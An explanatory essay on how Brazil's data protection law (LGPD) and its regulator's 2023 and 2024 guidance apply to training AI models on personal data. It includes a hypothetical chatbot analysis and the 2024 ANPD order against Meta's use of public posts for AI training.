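# Legal bases for training AI models under Brazil's data protection law (LGPD)

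## What the law allows: the LGPD's legal bases and the 2023 statement on children's data

Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD, Law 13.709 of 14 August 2018), governs what companies, public bodies and individuals may do with information about identified or identifiable people. Processing personal data is lawful only if it has one of the legal bases listed in the law. Congress has not added a basis for artificial intelligence, so a developer who wants to train a model on text, photographs or recordings of real people has to fit the training under one of the general bases.

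Under Art. 3, the LGPD applies to foreign developers on the same terms as Brazilian ones if they process data in Brazil, offer goods or services there, handle data about people who are there, or collected the data there (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)*, 2018, official text with amendments up to February 2026).

The LGPD's regulator, the ANPD, was the National Data Protection Authority until September 2025, when a provisional measure made it the National Data Protection Agency. Congress confirmed the change in Law 15.352 of 25 February 2026. In a technical note on its regulatory agenda, the ANPD (2026) describes the change as substantive because the rules for federal regulatory agencies now bind it directly. It also enforces the ECA Digital, a 2025 statute on children's safety online. The ANPD can fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped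 at R$50 million per infringement, and order it to delete data. Its interpretation of the LGPD is final within the public administration (Art. 55-J, XX), but courts can disagree.

### Why training needs a basis more than once

"Processing" in the LGPD covers every operation on personal data, including collection, classification, storage, use, extraction and deletion (Art. 5, X). A developer performs several of these operations before a model exists. It collects material from its own users or by web scraping, the automated copying of web pages. It then filters the material, and even removing names and phone numbers requires reading them first. To train the model, it adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until they capture patterns in the data. Once in use, the model may reproduce personal data in its answers or produce false statements about a real person.

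*Generative artificial intelligence* (Costa, Cebrian and colleagues, 2026), a background study by ANPD staff that takes no institutional position, adds the sharing of finished models to this list. Anyone who adapts someone else's model also receives any personal data its weights retain, though how much they retain is uncertain. The study describes models as mathematical objects that do not store specific information, but it also cites research on attacks that can reveal whether a given person's record was in the training data. Under Art. 12, data stop being personal only if nobody can undo the anonymisation with reasonable effort. Whether a model's weights pass that test probably depends on the model and on how good the attacks have become.

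A legal basis for one of these operations does not automatically cover the next. A social network has a basis for storing holiday photographs so that its users can show them to friends. Training an image generator on those photographs serves a different purpose, and Art. 6, I, bars later processing that is incompatible with the purposes the company originally gave.

### The candidates in Article 7

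Art. 7 lists ten legal bases for processing ordinary personal data. Six are of little use to a developer of general-purpose models: compliance with a legal duty, public policy (available only to the public administration), legal proceedings, the protection of life, health care and the protection of credit. The other four are consent, contract, research and legitimate interest.

Consent must be free, informed, unequivocal and given for a definite purpose. The controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) must prove that it obtained consent properly, and blanket authorisations are void (Art. 8, §§ 2 and 4). A clause in the terms of service about "improving our products" is therefore a weak basis for training. Developers that scrape data usually have no contact with the people whose consent they would need.

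People may revoke consent at any time, free of charge and by an easy procedure (Art. 8, § 5). Earlier processing remains valid as long as the person has not also asked for deletion, so withdrawal alone does not make a completed training run unlawful in retrospect. But processing must stop (Art. 15, III), and the controller must delete the data, subject to a few exceptions and "within the technical limits" of its activities (Art. 16). Deleting a photograph from a dataset is simple, but removing its influence from a trained model is harder, and the surest method, retraining without it, is expensive. The LGPD does not specify whether the duty to delete extends to the model's weights. A developer would presumably rely on the phrase about technical limits. Costa and colleagues list effective withdrawal among the open difficulties of generative AI and do not offer a solution.

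The contract basis (Art. 7, V) covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the data subject, or to take preliminary steps towards one, at that person's request. A customer who pays for a synthetic copy of their own voice is asking the company to train on their recordings. But people who opened an account to post pictures did not ask for a general-purpose model, and the company can run their accounts without building one. The basis does not cover people who never signed up.

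Only certain institutions can use research as a legal basis. Art. 7, IV permits studies by a "research body", which must anonymise the data whenever possible. Art. 5, XVIII defines a research body as a public body, or a private non-profit entity constituted under Brazilian law with its seat in Brazil, whose mission or stated objects include basic or applied research. A Brazilian federal university qualifies, but commercial AI laboratories and foreign non-profits do not, even if their work is scientific. Academic work still needs a legal basis, because Art. 4 exempts purely academic processing from most of the LGPD but not from Arts. 7 and 11. A university that trained a model as a study and then licensed it to a company would have to explain how the commercial use still counts as a study.

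### Legitimate interest and its conditions

This leaves most commercial developers with legitimate interest. Art. 7, IX permits processing necessary for the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the data subject's fundamental rights and freedoms prevail. This basis appeals to developers because it requires no one's permission, but Art. 10 attaches conditions.

The purpose must be legitimate, and the controller must assess it "from concrete situations". Supporting and promoting the controller's own activities can qualify, so a commercial purpose can be legitimate. A vague ambition to develop AI is not concrete enough to assess. The controller may process only the data strictly necessary for the purpose (§ 1). This limit is hard to reconcile with AI developers' tendency to gather as much data as they can, but Costa and colleagues read the necessity principle as allowing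 large training sets if developers take care before training to exclude unnecessary personal data.

The controller must also respect people's legitimate expectations, meaning what they could reasonably foresee being done with their data in that context. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil*, the ANPD held Meta to users' expectations in its July 2024 order. One could argue for a narrower reading that excludes companies pursuing their own ends, because Art. 10 mentions legitimate expectations only in item II, which concerns protecting the data subject's exercise of rights and providing services that benefit them.

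Transparency is a separate duty under § 2, and § 3 allows the ANPD to request an impact report, a written account of the processing, its risks and the safeguards. The report must at least describe the types of data, the methods of collection and security, and the controller's analysis of its measures to reduce risk (Art. 38). Art. 37 requires controllers to keep records of all their processing, especially when it relies on legitimate interest. The law does not specify how to weigh the company's interest against people's rights, but the ANPD set out a balancing test in February 2024.

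The LGPD contains no general right to refuse processing based on legitimate interest. Under Art. 18, § 2, people may object to processing carried out without their consent "in case of non-compliance" with the law, which on its face gives them no right to object if the controller complies. A right to opt out of AI training must therefore have another basis. The most plausible is the balancing of the controller's interests against people's rights, with the opt-out serving as a safeguard without which those rights would prevail.

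### Sensitive data

Art. 11 sets out a separate list of legal bases for sensitive data, and legitimate interest is not on it. Apart from consent, each basis applies only where the processing is "indispensable" for the stated purpose. Sensitive data means information on racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, membership of a union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation, health, sex life, genetics or biometrics.

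| Basis in Art. 11 | Could it support training? |
|---|---|
| Specific and separately highlighted consent, for specific purposes | Yes, where the developer deals directly with the people concerned; hardly for scraped data |
| Legal or regulatory duty of the controller | Hardly, unless a rule actually calls for the model |
| Public policies set out in laws or regulations | Only for the public administration |
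| Studies by a research body | Yes, for institutions that meet the Brazilian definition |
| Exercise of rights, including in contracts and proceedings | Hardly |
| Protection of life or physical safety | Hardly |
| Health care by professionals, health services or health authorities | Doubtful: it covers the procedure itself, and a tool for future patients is a stretch |
| Preventing fraud and protecting the person during electronic identification and authentication | Possibly, for a narrow model that checks identities |

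For a general-purpose model, then, only specific consent and research are plausible legal bases. Health data carry further restrictions. Controllers may not share them with one another for economic advantage, apart from exceptions tied to health services and patients' interests (Art. 11, § 4). A research body that obtains personal data for public health studies may not pass them to a third party (Art. 13, § 2). The first rule would restrict a hospital group's sale of patient records to an AI company, even before the company used them for training.

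The harder problem is identifying sensitive data, which are rarely labeled. Art. 11 also governs any processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person (§ 1). A photograph taken at a church or a complaint about a chemotherapy appointment can reveal such data, and a large collection of social media posts contains many of both. A developer relying on legitimate interest has to show either that it filtered out such material or that its processing does not reveal sensitive data in a harmful way.

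### Data that are already public

The LGPD has two separate rules on publicly available material. Neither allows developers to use all of it, although they often assume they can.

Art. 7, § 3 covers publicly accessible personal data, regardless of who published them. Anyone who processes such data must consider the purpose, good faith and public interest that justified making them available. For example, a public body's salary list is accessible so that citizens can monitor its spending, and using the list to train a model to guess people's incomes serves a very different purpose.

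Art. 7, § 4 waives the consent requirement for data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves, such as a post on an open profile, but the person's rights and the law's principles still apply. It matters who published the data. If a friend posts a picture of someone on an open page, the picture is publicly accessible, but the person in it has not made it public. The waiver is worded as an exception to the consent required by Art. 7, and Art. 11, which covers sensitive data, has no matching paragraph, so it would be risky to assume that the waiver extends to sensitive data.

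Costa and colleagues think § 4 is not a legal basis in itself. On their reading, companies that scrape the web must still identify a basis in Art. 7 or Art. 11, and publicly accessible sites remain subject to the LGPD. The text supports them, since § 4 waives only consent and, under § 6, that waiver releases nobody from the law's other obligations. Congress added § 7 in 2019 to deal with reuse. It permits new purposes for both kinds of public data, provided that the purposes are legitimate and specific and that the controller preserves people's rights and observes the law's principles. This is probably the most useful paragraph in the LGPD for a developer, because it allows public data to be used for purposes their publisher never had in mind. People can still ask what a company holds about them, have it corrected, and demand the deletion of anything excessive or unlawfully processed (Art.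 18).

### Children's data and the 2023 statement

Art. 14 requires anyone who processes the data of children or adolescents to do so in their best interest. Brazilian law treats people under 12 as children and those from 12 to 17 as adolescents. The consent rule in § 1 mentions only children, whose data "must" be processed with specific and highlighted consent from at least one parent or guardian. Under § 3, a controller may collect a child's data without that consent to contact the parents (once, without storing the data) or to protect the child.

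Read literally, this rules out legitimate interest for anyone under 12 and makes large-scale training on children's data nearly impossible. The literal reading was disputed from the start. In 2022 government lawyers put the question to the ANPD, which published a preliminary study and received 78 contributions during a comment period from 8 September to 7 October. Sabbat (2023), the director in charge of the file, reviewed the competing readings in a written opinion, *Voto nº 12/2023/DIR/AS/ANPD*.

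The consent-only reading takes § 1 literally. Sabbat acknowledged that the congressional committee that reported on the LGPD bill had read it this way. His main objection was that consent is freely given and can therefore be refused. If consent were the only basis, he argued, parents could stop a school from processing the data needed to enroll their child, and the child would lose an education that is plainly in the child's interest. The ANPD's technical staff added that parents facing constant requests would stop reading them, so their control would be largely an illusion.

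A second camp wanted to treat the data of children and adolescents like sensitive data, allowing processing only under the legal bases in Art. 11. Data Privacy Brasil (2022), a research organisation, argued for this together with the children's rights commission of the São Paulo bar, citing young people's presumed vulnerability and the duty of precaution. Sabbat replied that the definition of sensitive data is exhaustive and is based on the type of information rather than whom it concerns. He also thought that excluding contract, legitimate interest and credit protection in advance could block processing that benefits a child.

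The ANPD preferred to allow all the legal bases in Arts. 7 and 11 for children's data, provided the child's best interest comes first. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) noted that this position matched Statement 684 of a conference of civil law jurists, and Sabbat cited similar guidance from the British data protection regulator.

The school example is a good reason to reject the consent-only reading, but not the Art. 11 reading, since Art. 11 already covers legal duties, public policies and health care. The Art. 11 reading differed from the ANPD's on a handful of mostly commercial bases, of which legitimate interest is the one that matters for AI training.

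The directors adopted Enunciado CD/ANPD 1/2023 on 22 May 2023. The ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo do Conselho Diretor nº 11/2023* (2023) records four votes with Sabbat and none against. Under the final wording, which ANPD slides reproduce, controllers may rely on Art. 7 or Art. 11 for children's and adolescents' data as long as the best interest of the child or adolescent is "observed and prevailing", with an assessment in each case. Sabbat had added "prevailing" to the draft. He also wanted all of Art. 14 to apply, not just its opening sentence, and the final text refers to the whole article.

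Children's rights groups objected. Instituto Alana's *O melhor interesse e a base legal do legítimo interesse* (2023) asked the ANPD to reconsider because children's data demand the highest protection. The concern is that if a company can choose another basis when it finds parental consent inconvenient, the "must" in § 1 becomes optional and the two narrow exceptions Congress wrote in § 3 seem unnecessary. The ANPD's staff answered that § 1 still fixes the form consent must take whenever consent is the basis, and that the statement is no "blank cheque" because the agency can restrict particular bases in particular situations. They also maintained that critics had raised risks but no legal limitations, which is hard to reconcile with the committee report.

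The 2023 statement requires controllers to show, through a careful, reasoned and recorded assessment, that the child's interest prevails. This is easy for a school or a hospital. An AI developer has to explain what a child gains from having photographs in a training set, and the ANPD faulted Meta in 2024 for offering no such explanation. Legitimate interest is therefore available for children's data in principle, but few developers of general-purpose models could easily meet this requirement.

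The statement binds only the ANPD, so a judge could still adopt the consent-only reading. Sabbat recognised this and urged the agency to prepare a regulation that would bind everyone. The agency opened a consultation on such a regulation in June 2024 (Data Privacy Brasil, *Tomada de Subsídios em Direitos de Crianças*, 2024).

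## The February 2024 guidance: how to test a claim of legitimate interest

The ANPD published its guide to legitimate interest, *Hipóteses legais de tratamento de dados pessoais* (Teófilo, Costa and colleagues, 2024), on 2 February 2024. The guide defines what makes an interest legitimate and proposes a test for balancing that interest against people's rights. It is meant for every kind of controller, so an AI developer has to work out how it applies to training.

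ANPD staff put a draft of the guide out for comment in August 2023 and received 61 contributions. In *Voto nº 2/2024/DIR-JR/CD/ANPD*, Rael (2024), the director in charge, classed guides as soft law that the agency uses to set out good practice. Three directors voted with him and none against, according to the ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 03/2024* (2024). Because the guide is soft law, the agency can fine a company for breaching the LGPD but not merely for departing from the guide. The difference may be small in practice, since the ANPD interprets both.

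The guide contains seven examples: a clinic's patient records, a school's wi-fi, advertising in a children's geography app, cameras in a shopping centre, a university's book promotions, a language school's discount for university staff, and software that monitors employees. None involves training a model, and neither do the two annexes, a summary table and a blank test form. The guide's most relevant remark is that a test may need more detail and rigour for new technologies that use massive quantities of personal data.

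BSA (2023), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and IBM, asked the ANPD to recognise testing AI systems for bias as a potential legitimate interest, but the final guidance does not mention it. Recognition might have helped less than BSA hoped, because testing for racial bias often requires data on race, which are sensitive and so cannot be processed on the basis of legitimate interest.

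### When an interest is legitimate

Teófilo and colleagues define an interest as any benefit or gain from the processing. It is legitimate if it is compatible with the law, arises from a concrete situation, and is tied to legitimate, specific and explicit purposes.

The interest must be compatible with Brazilian law as a whole, not just the LGPD. A developer that infringed copyright when collecting text, for example, would seem to fail this requirement before any weighing of interests began.

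Under the guidance, a concrete situation is real, clear and precise. It may lie in the near future but may not be speculative, and the guidance rejects interests unconnected with the controller's current activities. These rules can seem to conflict. A retailer that plans to launch a chatbot next spring has an interest in the near future, but it does not build chatbots today. The sensible reading is probably that the plan must grow out of the company's existing business, and this one does because the retailer already answers customers' questions. A call centre has no legitimate interest in keeping old recordings in case it someday wants to train a speech model. An AI laboratory passes easily because it already trains models.

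The requirement of a specific purpose is harder for developers to meet. The company must describe its purpose precisely enough to set the limits of the processing and allow someone to weigh it. But companies often build a general-purpose model before they know what customers will use it for. "To train a model that answers questions in Portuguese" is more specific than "to develop AI", but it still allows many uses.

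Commenting on the 2023 draft for Data Privacy Brasil, Mendonça, Martins and Santos objected in *Contribuição Data Privacy Brasil* that "improving services" could mean anything from repairing a web page to profiling every visitor. They asked the ANPD to list purposes that would not qualify, but the final guide has no such list. The agency had already found "improvement of services" and "personalisation of resources" too generic in a 2021 technical note on WhatsApp's privacy policy, as Bentes, Bioni and colleagues recount in *Para além da proteção de dados* (2023). A developer that names "improving our AI" as its purpose can expect the same objection.

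The interest may also belong to a third party, including society as a whole. A developer could therefore argue that Brazilians benefit from a model that handles Portuguese well. The developer must meet the same conditions and also show that the interest really is the third party's. The guidance takes this extra requirement almost word for word from Data Privacy Brasil's comments.

### The three phases of the balancing test

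The form in the second annex has fields for the processing operation, the date, later updates and the name of whoever filled it in. It is optional, and a company may adapt it or choose another method that complies with the LGPD. A short test is enough where the impact on people is clearly low. Each specific purpose needs its own test, so a company that trained a model to answer questions and later used the same data to target advertising would need a new one. BSA wanted to delete the word "specific" because it feared that companies would have to repeat the test for processing with one general aim, but the ANPD kept the word.

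In the purpose step, the company first checks what kind of data it has. If the data are sensitive, it cannot use legitimate interest and must find a legal basis in Art. 11. If the data concern children or adolescents, the minors' best interest must prevail. The company then identifies the interest and applies the three conditions above.

**Necessity.** The company asks whether it needs the processing to achieve that purpose, whether it is using only the data strictly necessary, and whether other reasonable means would be less intrusive. The phrase "other reasonable means" matches a suggestion by BSA and gives companies some room, because they need not adopt impractical alternatives.

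**Balancing and safeguards.** The company weighs its interest against the effects on people, considered from their point of view. It answers questions on the form about freedom of expression and movement, discrimination, privacy, and physical and moral integrity, and then about safeguards, transparency and ways to opt out. If people's rights and legitimate expectations outweigh the company's interest, it must not rely on legitimate interest.

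A company can pass the test even if its processing causes some harm. According to Teófilo and colleagues, the LGPD does not require "zero impact", but it does require companies to minimise harm and take it into account when choosing safeguards. The final guidance is somewhat more favourable to companies than the 2023 draft. The draft, as BSA quoted it, called for safeguards that would ensure that people's rights prevailed, while the final version calls for ones that make the company's interest compatible with respect for those rights.

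Legitimate expectation belongs to this last phase. The company must be able to show that people would reasonably expect the processing in that context. It need not ask what a particular person expected. The drafters name four factors, among others:

- whether the company had a prior relationship with the person;
- where the data came from and how the company obtained them: directly, from a third party or from public sources;
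- the context and time of collection;
- the original purpose of collection and its compatibility with the new processing.

The last factor refers to the "intended purpose" in the main text, but to the "original purpose" in both annexes and the draft. "Original" makes better sense, since the point is to compare a later use with an earlier one.

The guide assigns no weights to these factors, but its employee-monitoring example shows that a company cannot create an expectation simply by announcing what it will do. In the example, an employer records webcam images and every keystroke to measure productivity. The guide concludes that this violates employees' expectations even if the privacy policy mentioned it, because the collection is excessive and employees have no effective way to resist. A line about AI training in a privacy policy would therefore help a developer show that people expected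 the training, but would not be enough on its own.

### What a company must document for children's data

A company that relies on legitimate interest for children's or adolescents' data has to carry out the test and keep a record that demonstrates three points:

- what it considered to be the child's or adolescent's best interest;
- which criteria it used to weigh their rights against its own interest or a third party's;
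- that the processing does not create disproportionate and excessive risks or impacts for them.

According to the guidance, legitimate interest tends to suit young people's data better when the company already deals directly with them and the processing protects them or supports a service that benefits them. Otherwise, the company must take extra care and look for less invasive means. If the test is inconclusive, or the company cannot find adequate safeguards, it must use another legal basis or not process the data.

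Mendonça and colleagues asked the ANPD to replace "tends to" with firm conditions, but the final text keeps the softer wording. They also asked for an impact report whenever a company processes children's data on the basis of legitimate interest. The ANPD requires one only for high-risk processing, and they explain that this means the processing must also be large in scale or capable of significantly affecting people's rights. The disagreement makes little difference for AI training, because a large training set that includes children meets that threshold anyway.

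Their deeper objection is that a child's best interest cannot be balanced against other interests if it must always come first. They quoted the scholars Caitlin Mulholland and Mariana Palmeira, who argued in 2021, before there was a draft, that the child's best interest is a prior filter that prevents any other interest from prevailing. The ANPD answers with its 2023 statement, which it repeats in the guide and interprets as making best interest an additional requirement. That answer works where the interests coincide. In the shopping-centre example, the cameras protect the premises and also help staff find lost children, so the owner does not have to override anyone's interest.

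Data Privacy Brasil's alternative also has a weakness. Mendonça and colleagues argued that the cameras could rely on the Art. 11 basis for preventing fraud and protecting people's safety. But that basis covers only identification and authentication in electronic systems, which a corridor camera does not perform.

### A hypothetical chatbot

Suppose a firm wants to pretrain a chatbot (the first and broadest stage of training) on 10 million public posts from a social network it does not run. One per cent of the posts, or 100,000, reveal something about the author's health. The firm's filter catches 95% of these, leaving 5,000.

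Those 5,000 posts fail the test at the purpose phase, so the firm cannot rely on legitimate interest to use them, however well it does on the rest of the test. It would need consent or another basis from Art. 11, and it cannot ask for consent because it does not know which posts they are. About one in 2,000 of the remaining posts reveals health data, so a staff member who checked 2,000 at random would find one on average. A filter that caught 99.9% of the posts revealing health data would leave 100 rather than 5,000. The firm could also make the filter stricter, though this would discard many harmless posts. If it wrongly removed 2% of the 9.9 million harmless posts, it would lose 198,000, which it could probably spare.

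Even with a perfect filter, the firm has to collect and scan the health posts to remove them, so Art. 11, read strictly, applies to the filtering itself. Teófilo and colleagues do not discuss this problem. A regulator would have little reason to punish a firm for filtering, and excluding patient forums and similar sources before collection would at least reduce the problem.

The firm should also try to exclude minors' accounts, because it has no relationship with these users and would struggle to explain how the training serves their best interest. For adults' posts, it can show a lawful and concrete interest because it is building a chatbot now, but its purpose has to be narrower than "AI development".

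At the necessity phase, the firm has to explain why it needs people's posts when it could license books or newspapers. Perhaps it needs informal Portuguese, which is scarce in edited text. It would still have to remove usernames and phone numbers where it can, and justify using 10 million posts. It could do this by training small versions of the model on 1, 3 and 10 million posts. If performance stops improving at 3 million, the other 7 million are not strictly necessary.

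The firm does badly in the balancing phase. It has never dealt with the people whose posts it took from public pages. They wrote the posts to talk to friends or argue about football, in some cases perhaps years before chatbots were widely known. The model might repeat an address or make up an accusation against a real person. Safeguards could include a public notice, a simple way to opt out before training begins, and controls on what the chatbot reveals. Because the ANPD does not demand zero impact, these safeguards could in principle justify using the adults' posts that contain no sensitive data. Without them, the firm should probably fail the test.

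A shop that fine-tunes an existing model, continuing its training on a small specialised dataset, is in a much stronger position. Suppose it uses its own customers' support chats to train the model to draft replies about deliveries and returns. This purpose is specific and close to the customers' reason for writing. The shop collected the chats directly, can choose recent ones, and can tell customers at the start of each chat how to opt out. It can also mask names and order numbers, since the model does not need them to learn the returns policy.

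The shop still has to remove a message in which a customer says she is returning shoes because pregnancy has made her feet swell. If the shop lets a software supplier use the chats to train a model for other clients, the purpose changes and the shop needs a new test. Customers are much less likely to expect that use.

### Is the test compulsory?

The guide is inconsistent about whether a balancing test is mandatory. It says the test "must" precede processing based on legitimate interest, but two pages later calls it good practice and a recommended measure. The ANPD's legal office had advised on whether the test should be obligatory. Rael preferred the drafters' wording and described the test as a condition for using legitimate interest, not a formality. But in the same opinion he called guides a place for good practice, so his vote does not remove the ambiguity.

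In *O legítimo interesse na visão da ANPD* (2024), Palhares, a practising lawyer, criticised the final text, which he read as creating a duty to document that the LGPD does not expressly contain. He argued that large companies would have to write hundreds of tests, some for trivial processing, and that small ones would struggle. If the ANPD wanted to impose such a duty, he thought it should have issued a resolution or a formal statement. He still advised companies to comply because he expected the agency to treat a missing test as a breach of the accountability principle.

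The guide already allows a brief test where the impact is low, which answers part of the criticism. The requirement was also not entirely new. Bentes and colleagues report that the ANPD had already required a prior test in its guide for election campaigns. Palhares is right that no article of the LGPD prescribes the form of the test. But under Art. 7, IX, a company cannot rely on legitimate interest when people's rights prevail, and it cannot know whether they do without weighing them. The LGPD also requires companies to keep records and to be able to demonstrate compliance. The best reading is that a company must do the weighing but need not use the template, and that without any written record it will have trouble proving that it did the weighing. Doing the test beforehand is especially important for AI because training is hard to undo.

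Mendonça and colleagues had also asked the ANPD to recommend that companies publish a version of each test. The final guide tells companies to inform people about the processing and record their reasoning, but it does not tell them to publish the test. People may therefore have to contest an assessment they have never seen.

### The right to object and the opt-out

Teófilo and colleagues describe an "effective possibility" of objecting to processing based on legitimate interest, but limit it, as Art. 18, § 2 does, to processing that violates the LGPD. Someone who thinks a company has misjudged the balance or violated their legitimate expectations may object, ask the company to stop and request deletion. If the company refuses, the person can petition the ANPD.

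The right to object under Art. 18 is narrower than a free opt-out, such as unsubscribing from a mailing list, which requires neither a reason nor any wrongdoing by the sender. Someone who objects under Art. 18 is alleging a breach, and the company is the first to decide whether it committed one.

The guide supports basing an opt-out on the balancing test instead. The form asks whether the company will provide an easy way for people to unsubscribe, object and request deletion. In the book-promotion example, the guide counts the unsubscribe link as a safeguard that reduces the risk to people's rights. If a company needed an opt-out to pass the test but omitted it, its processing would breach the LGPD, and the right to object would apply after all.

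Mendonça and colleagues wanted the ANPD to go further and make legitimate interest depend on effective ways for people to exercise their rights. They cited a 2022 Belgian decision against IAB Europe, an advertising industry body. By their account, IAB Europe's handling of users' advertising preferences passed the purpose and necessity phases of the test but failed the balancing phase, because it neither informed users properly nor let them object. The precedent applies only partly in Brazil, because European law, unlike the LGPD, grants a right to object that does not depend on a breach. The ANPD adopted part of the suggestion. Its final guide mentions such mechanisms when it discusses legitimate expectation and calls it "important" to provide them, but does not make them a condition in every case.

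The ANPD has also been working on a regulation of data subjects' rights, which could clarify the matter. It opened a consultation on the rule the day it released the guide, according to Baptista's *ANPD inicia 2024 com múltiplas iniciativas* (2024). A legal opinion from the federal attorney's office, AGU (2025), lists objection among the topics the drafting team discussed.

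## The Meta and X cases: the law applied to AI training from July 2024

Five months after publishing the guide, the ANPD had to apply it to large-scale AI training. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had changed its privacy policy to allow it to train generative AI on people's public posts, including photos, videos and captions, but not on private messages. The policy took effect on 26 June 2024. Meta gave legitimate interest as its legal basis, citing its own interests and those of its users and others.

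Meta told Europeans about the change by email and in its apps. Lima and Augustini's *O caso ANPD v. Meta* reports that Meta suspended its European plans on 14 June after the Irish data protection regulator objected. Brazilians received no message and learned of the change largely because the European dispute made the news.

### Idec's complaint

On 26 June the consumer group Idec asked the ANPD, the national consumer secretariat and the competition authority to intervene. In its complaint, *Utilização compulsória de dados de consumidores para treinamento de inteligência artificial* (2024), Idec argued that training AI is a means, not a purpose. Meta had told Europeans that it wanted the data "to develop and improve AI", but had not explained which model it was building or what users would gain. This was probably Idec's best point, because the guide requires a specific purpose.

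Idec also argued that Meta's interest was unrelated to its current activities, since Brazilians could not yet use its generative AI. This argument is less convincing, because Meta was already developing its Llama models and the test in the guide depends on what the company does, not on whether each product has reached Brazil.

The complaint treated photographs as an obvious source of biometric data, which are sensitive. But the LGPD does not define biometric data, and an ordinary photograph arguably becomes biometric only when software measures the face in it. Captions and posts that state a person's illness or religion are more clearly sensitive data.

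Idec wanted the ANPD to suspend Meta's new policy and prohibit training without prior consent, rather than allow it with an opt-out. The ANPD suspended the policy but never adopted the consent requirement.

### The order of 2 July

The ANPD's board ordered Meta to stop the processing immediately or face a fine of R$50,000 a day, as Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* records. The order covered all of Meta's products and also protected people without accounts, whose data Meta might hold because someone else had posted it. The fine was less than US$9,000 a day, according to BOOM's *Meta Faces Suspension Of AI Privacy Policy In Brazil*, so the suspension was a much bigger threat to Meta than the fine. Facebook alone had 102 million active users in Brazil.

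This was a preventive measure, a provisional order that stops processing before an investigation ends. The board found signs of violations and an "imminent risk of serious and irreparable or difficult-to-repair damage" to people's rights, but did not have to establish that Meta had broken the law. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ANPD opened the inspection on its own initiative, while Lima and Augustini credit Idec with prompting it. Both may be right, since the ANPD had told a news outlet on 19 June that it would question Meta about the missing notice.

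The board adopted the reasoning of Director Miriam Wimmer in Vote 11/2024, her written opinion on the case. Wimmer first argued that photos, audio, video and text can reveal a person's politics, religion or sex life, which makes them sensitive data that cannot be processed on the basis of legitimate interest. Applied in full, this argument would rule out legitimate interest for almost any large, unfiltered collection of social media posts. The ANPD's August decision did not go that far.

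Wimmer then argued that Meta would have a problem even without sensitive data. People had posted mainly for friends and family, often years before Meta announced the new use, and could not reasonably have expected their posts to be used for training. Of the guide's four factors for judging legitimate expectation, only the prior relationship clearly favoured Meta, and it did not cover non-users. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the decision did not address whether public data from Meta's own platforms should be treated differently from public data elsewhere on the web.

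Her next two objections concerned the way Meta treated Brazilians. Europeans had received a direct notice with a link, and could reach the objection form in three clicks. In Brazil, people had to find the privacy policy for themselves, and the route to the form took eight steps by the ANPD's count (Idec counted nine). On Instagram, as Lima and Augustini describe it, a user had to:

1. open the menu on their profile;
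2. scroll down to "About";
3. choose the privacy policy;
4. open a second menu;
5. select "Other policies and articles";
6. find the page on generative AI;
7. locate the link to the right to object within the text;
8. fill in a form, give reasons and send it.

Idec had pointed out that requests were confirmed automatically, so requiring reasons seemed only to discourage people. Wimmer relied on the ANPD's cookie guidelines, which call for simple and intuitive tools, and on the agency's 2021 recommendation about users' rights from its review of WhatsApp's privacy policy. In effect, she treated an easy opt-out as part of what makes legitimate interest acceptable for training, even though Meta could have replied that it was natural to ask for reasons because the right to object in Art. 18 depends on a breach.

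The last objection was that Meta had not explained how training on children's and adolescents' data served their best interest, and that its policy offered no safeguards for them. Accounts of the vote differ on what Meta should have done. Lima and Augustini report that Wimmer also faulted Meta for failing to show that it had parental consent. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the decision as leaving legitimate interest available if the company documents a balancing test in which the child's best interest prevails. The Forum's reading fits the ANPD's 2023 statement better, and the board would probably have said so if it were abandoning that statement a year later.

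In *Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024), a note available from Desinformante, Data Privacy Brasil called the measure well founded and an important precedent. It argued that without stricter commitments to keep children's data out of training, commercial exploitation could cause serious harm.

Meta said it was disappointed and called the order a "setback for innovation" that would delay the benefits of AI. It had responded similarly to the Irish regulator, adding that it was more transparent than Google and OpenAI. Meta's complaint about delay did not explain why Brazilians had to take eight steps when Europeans had three, although delay is a real drawback that a regulator should consider.

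### From the refusal to the compliance plan

Meta asked the ANPD to lift the order or, failing that, to give it more time to prove that it had stopped. On 10 July the board refused to lift the order. Director Joacil Rael, whose Vote 19/2024 set out the reasoning, acknowledged that Meta intended to adopt safeguards but found no date for them and no evidence that any were in place. The board extended the deadline for proof because it accepted that Meta could not technically confirm a full suspension within the original five working days. It also gave the company five more working days to submit a compliance plan.

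On 30 August the board accepted the plan and lifted the suspension, except for data on people under 18. In *A ANPD e a Governança em Rede*, Tonin, Cella and Stafforti describe the agency as both regulator and mediator in the case. That description suits this stage well, since Meta changed how it informed people and the ANPD let it resume training. The table compares the July objections with what changed.

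| Objection in July | What changed by 30 August | Does this answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilians received no notice | Email and app notifications at least 30 days before the new processing, with clearer banners and a clearer privacy notice | Yes for users; non-users still receive nothing directly |
| Opting out took eight steps | A link to the form, fewer clicks, and access for non-users | Mostly, though the ANPD set no standard for how simple an opt-out must be |
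| People could not have expected the use | No separate remedy beyond notice and the opt-out | Partly; the case is weakest for old posts and non-users |
| Posts and photos may reveal sensitive data | Pseudonymisation during pretraining and security against re-identification | No |
| Nothing showed that training served children | The ANPD kept the suspension for under-18s | The ban avoids the question |

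Meta began notifying users on 3 September, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users* (2024), which reproduces a Reuters report. After 30 days' notice, training on their data could resume in early October at the earliest.

Suppose a woman wrote on an open Facebook page in 2012 that her mother had breast cancer. Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details with codes, so that linking the data to a person requires additional information kept separately. Replacing both women's names would still leave the diagnosis in the training data. Pseudonymisation reduces the harm from a leak and makes the model less likely to repeat a name, but the post would remain sensitive personal data about health as long as Meta could reconnect it with its author.

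The woman could not have expected in 2012 that Meta would train a chatbot on her post, but she would get an email a month in advance and could opt out through a working form. Unlike the monitored employees in the ANPD's guide, she has a real chance to prevent the training. Her mother, if she has no account, would have to learn about the training from someone else and then find the form. Extending the opt-out to non-users was an improvement, but few people look for a form on a network they do not use.

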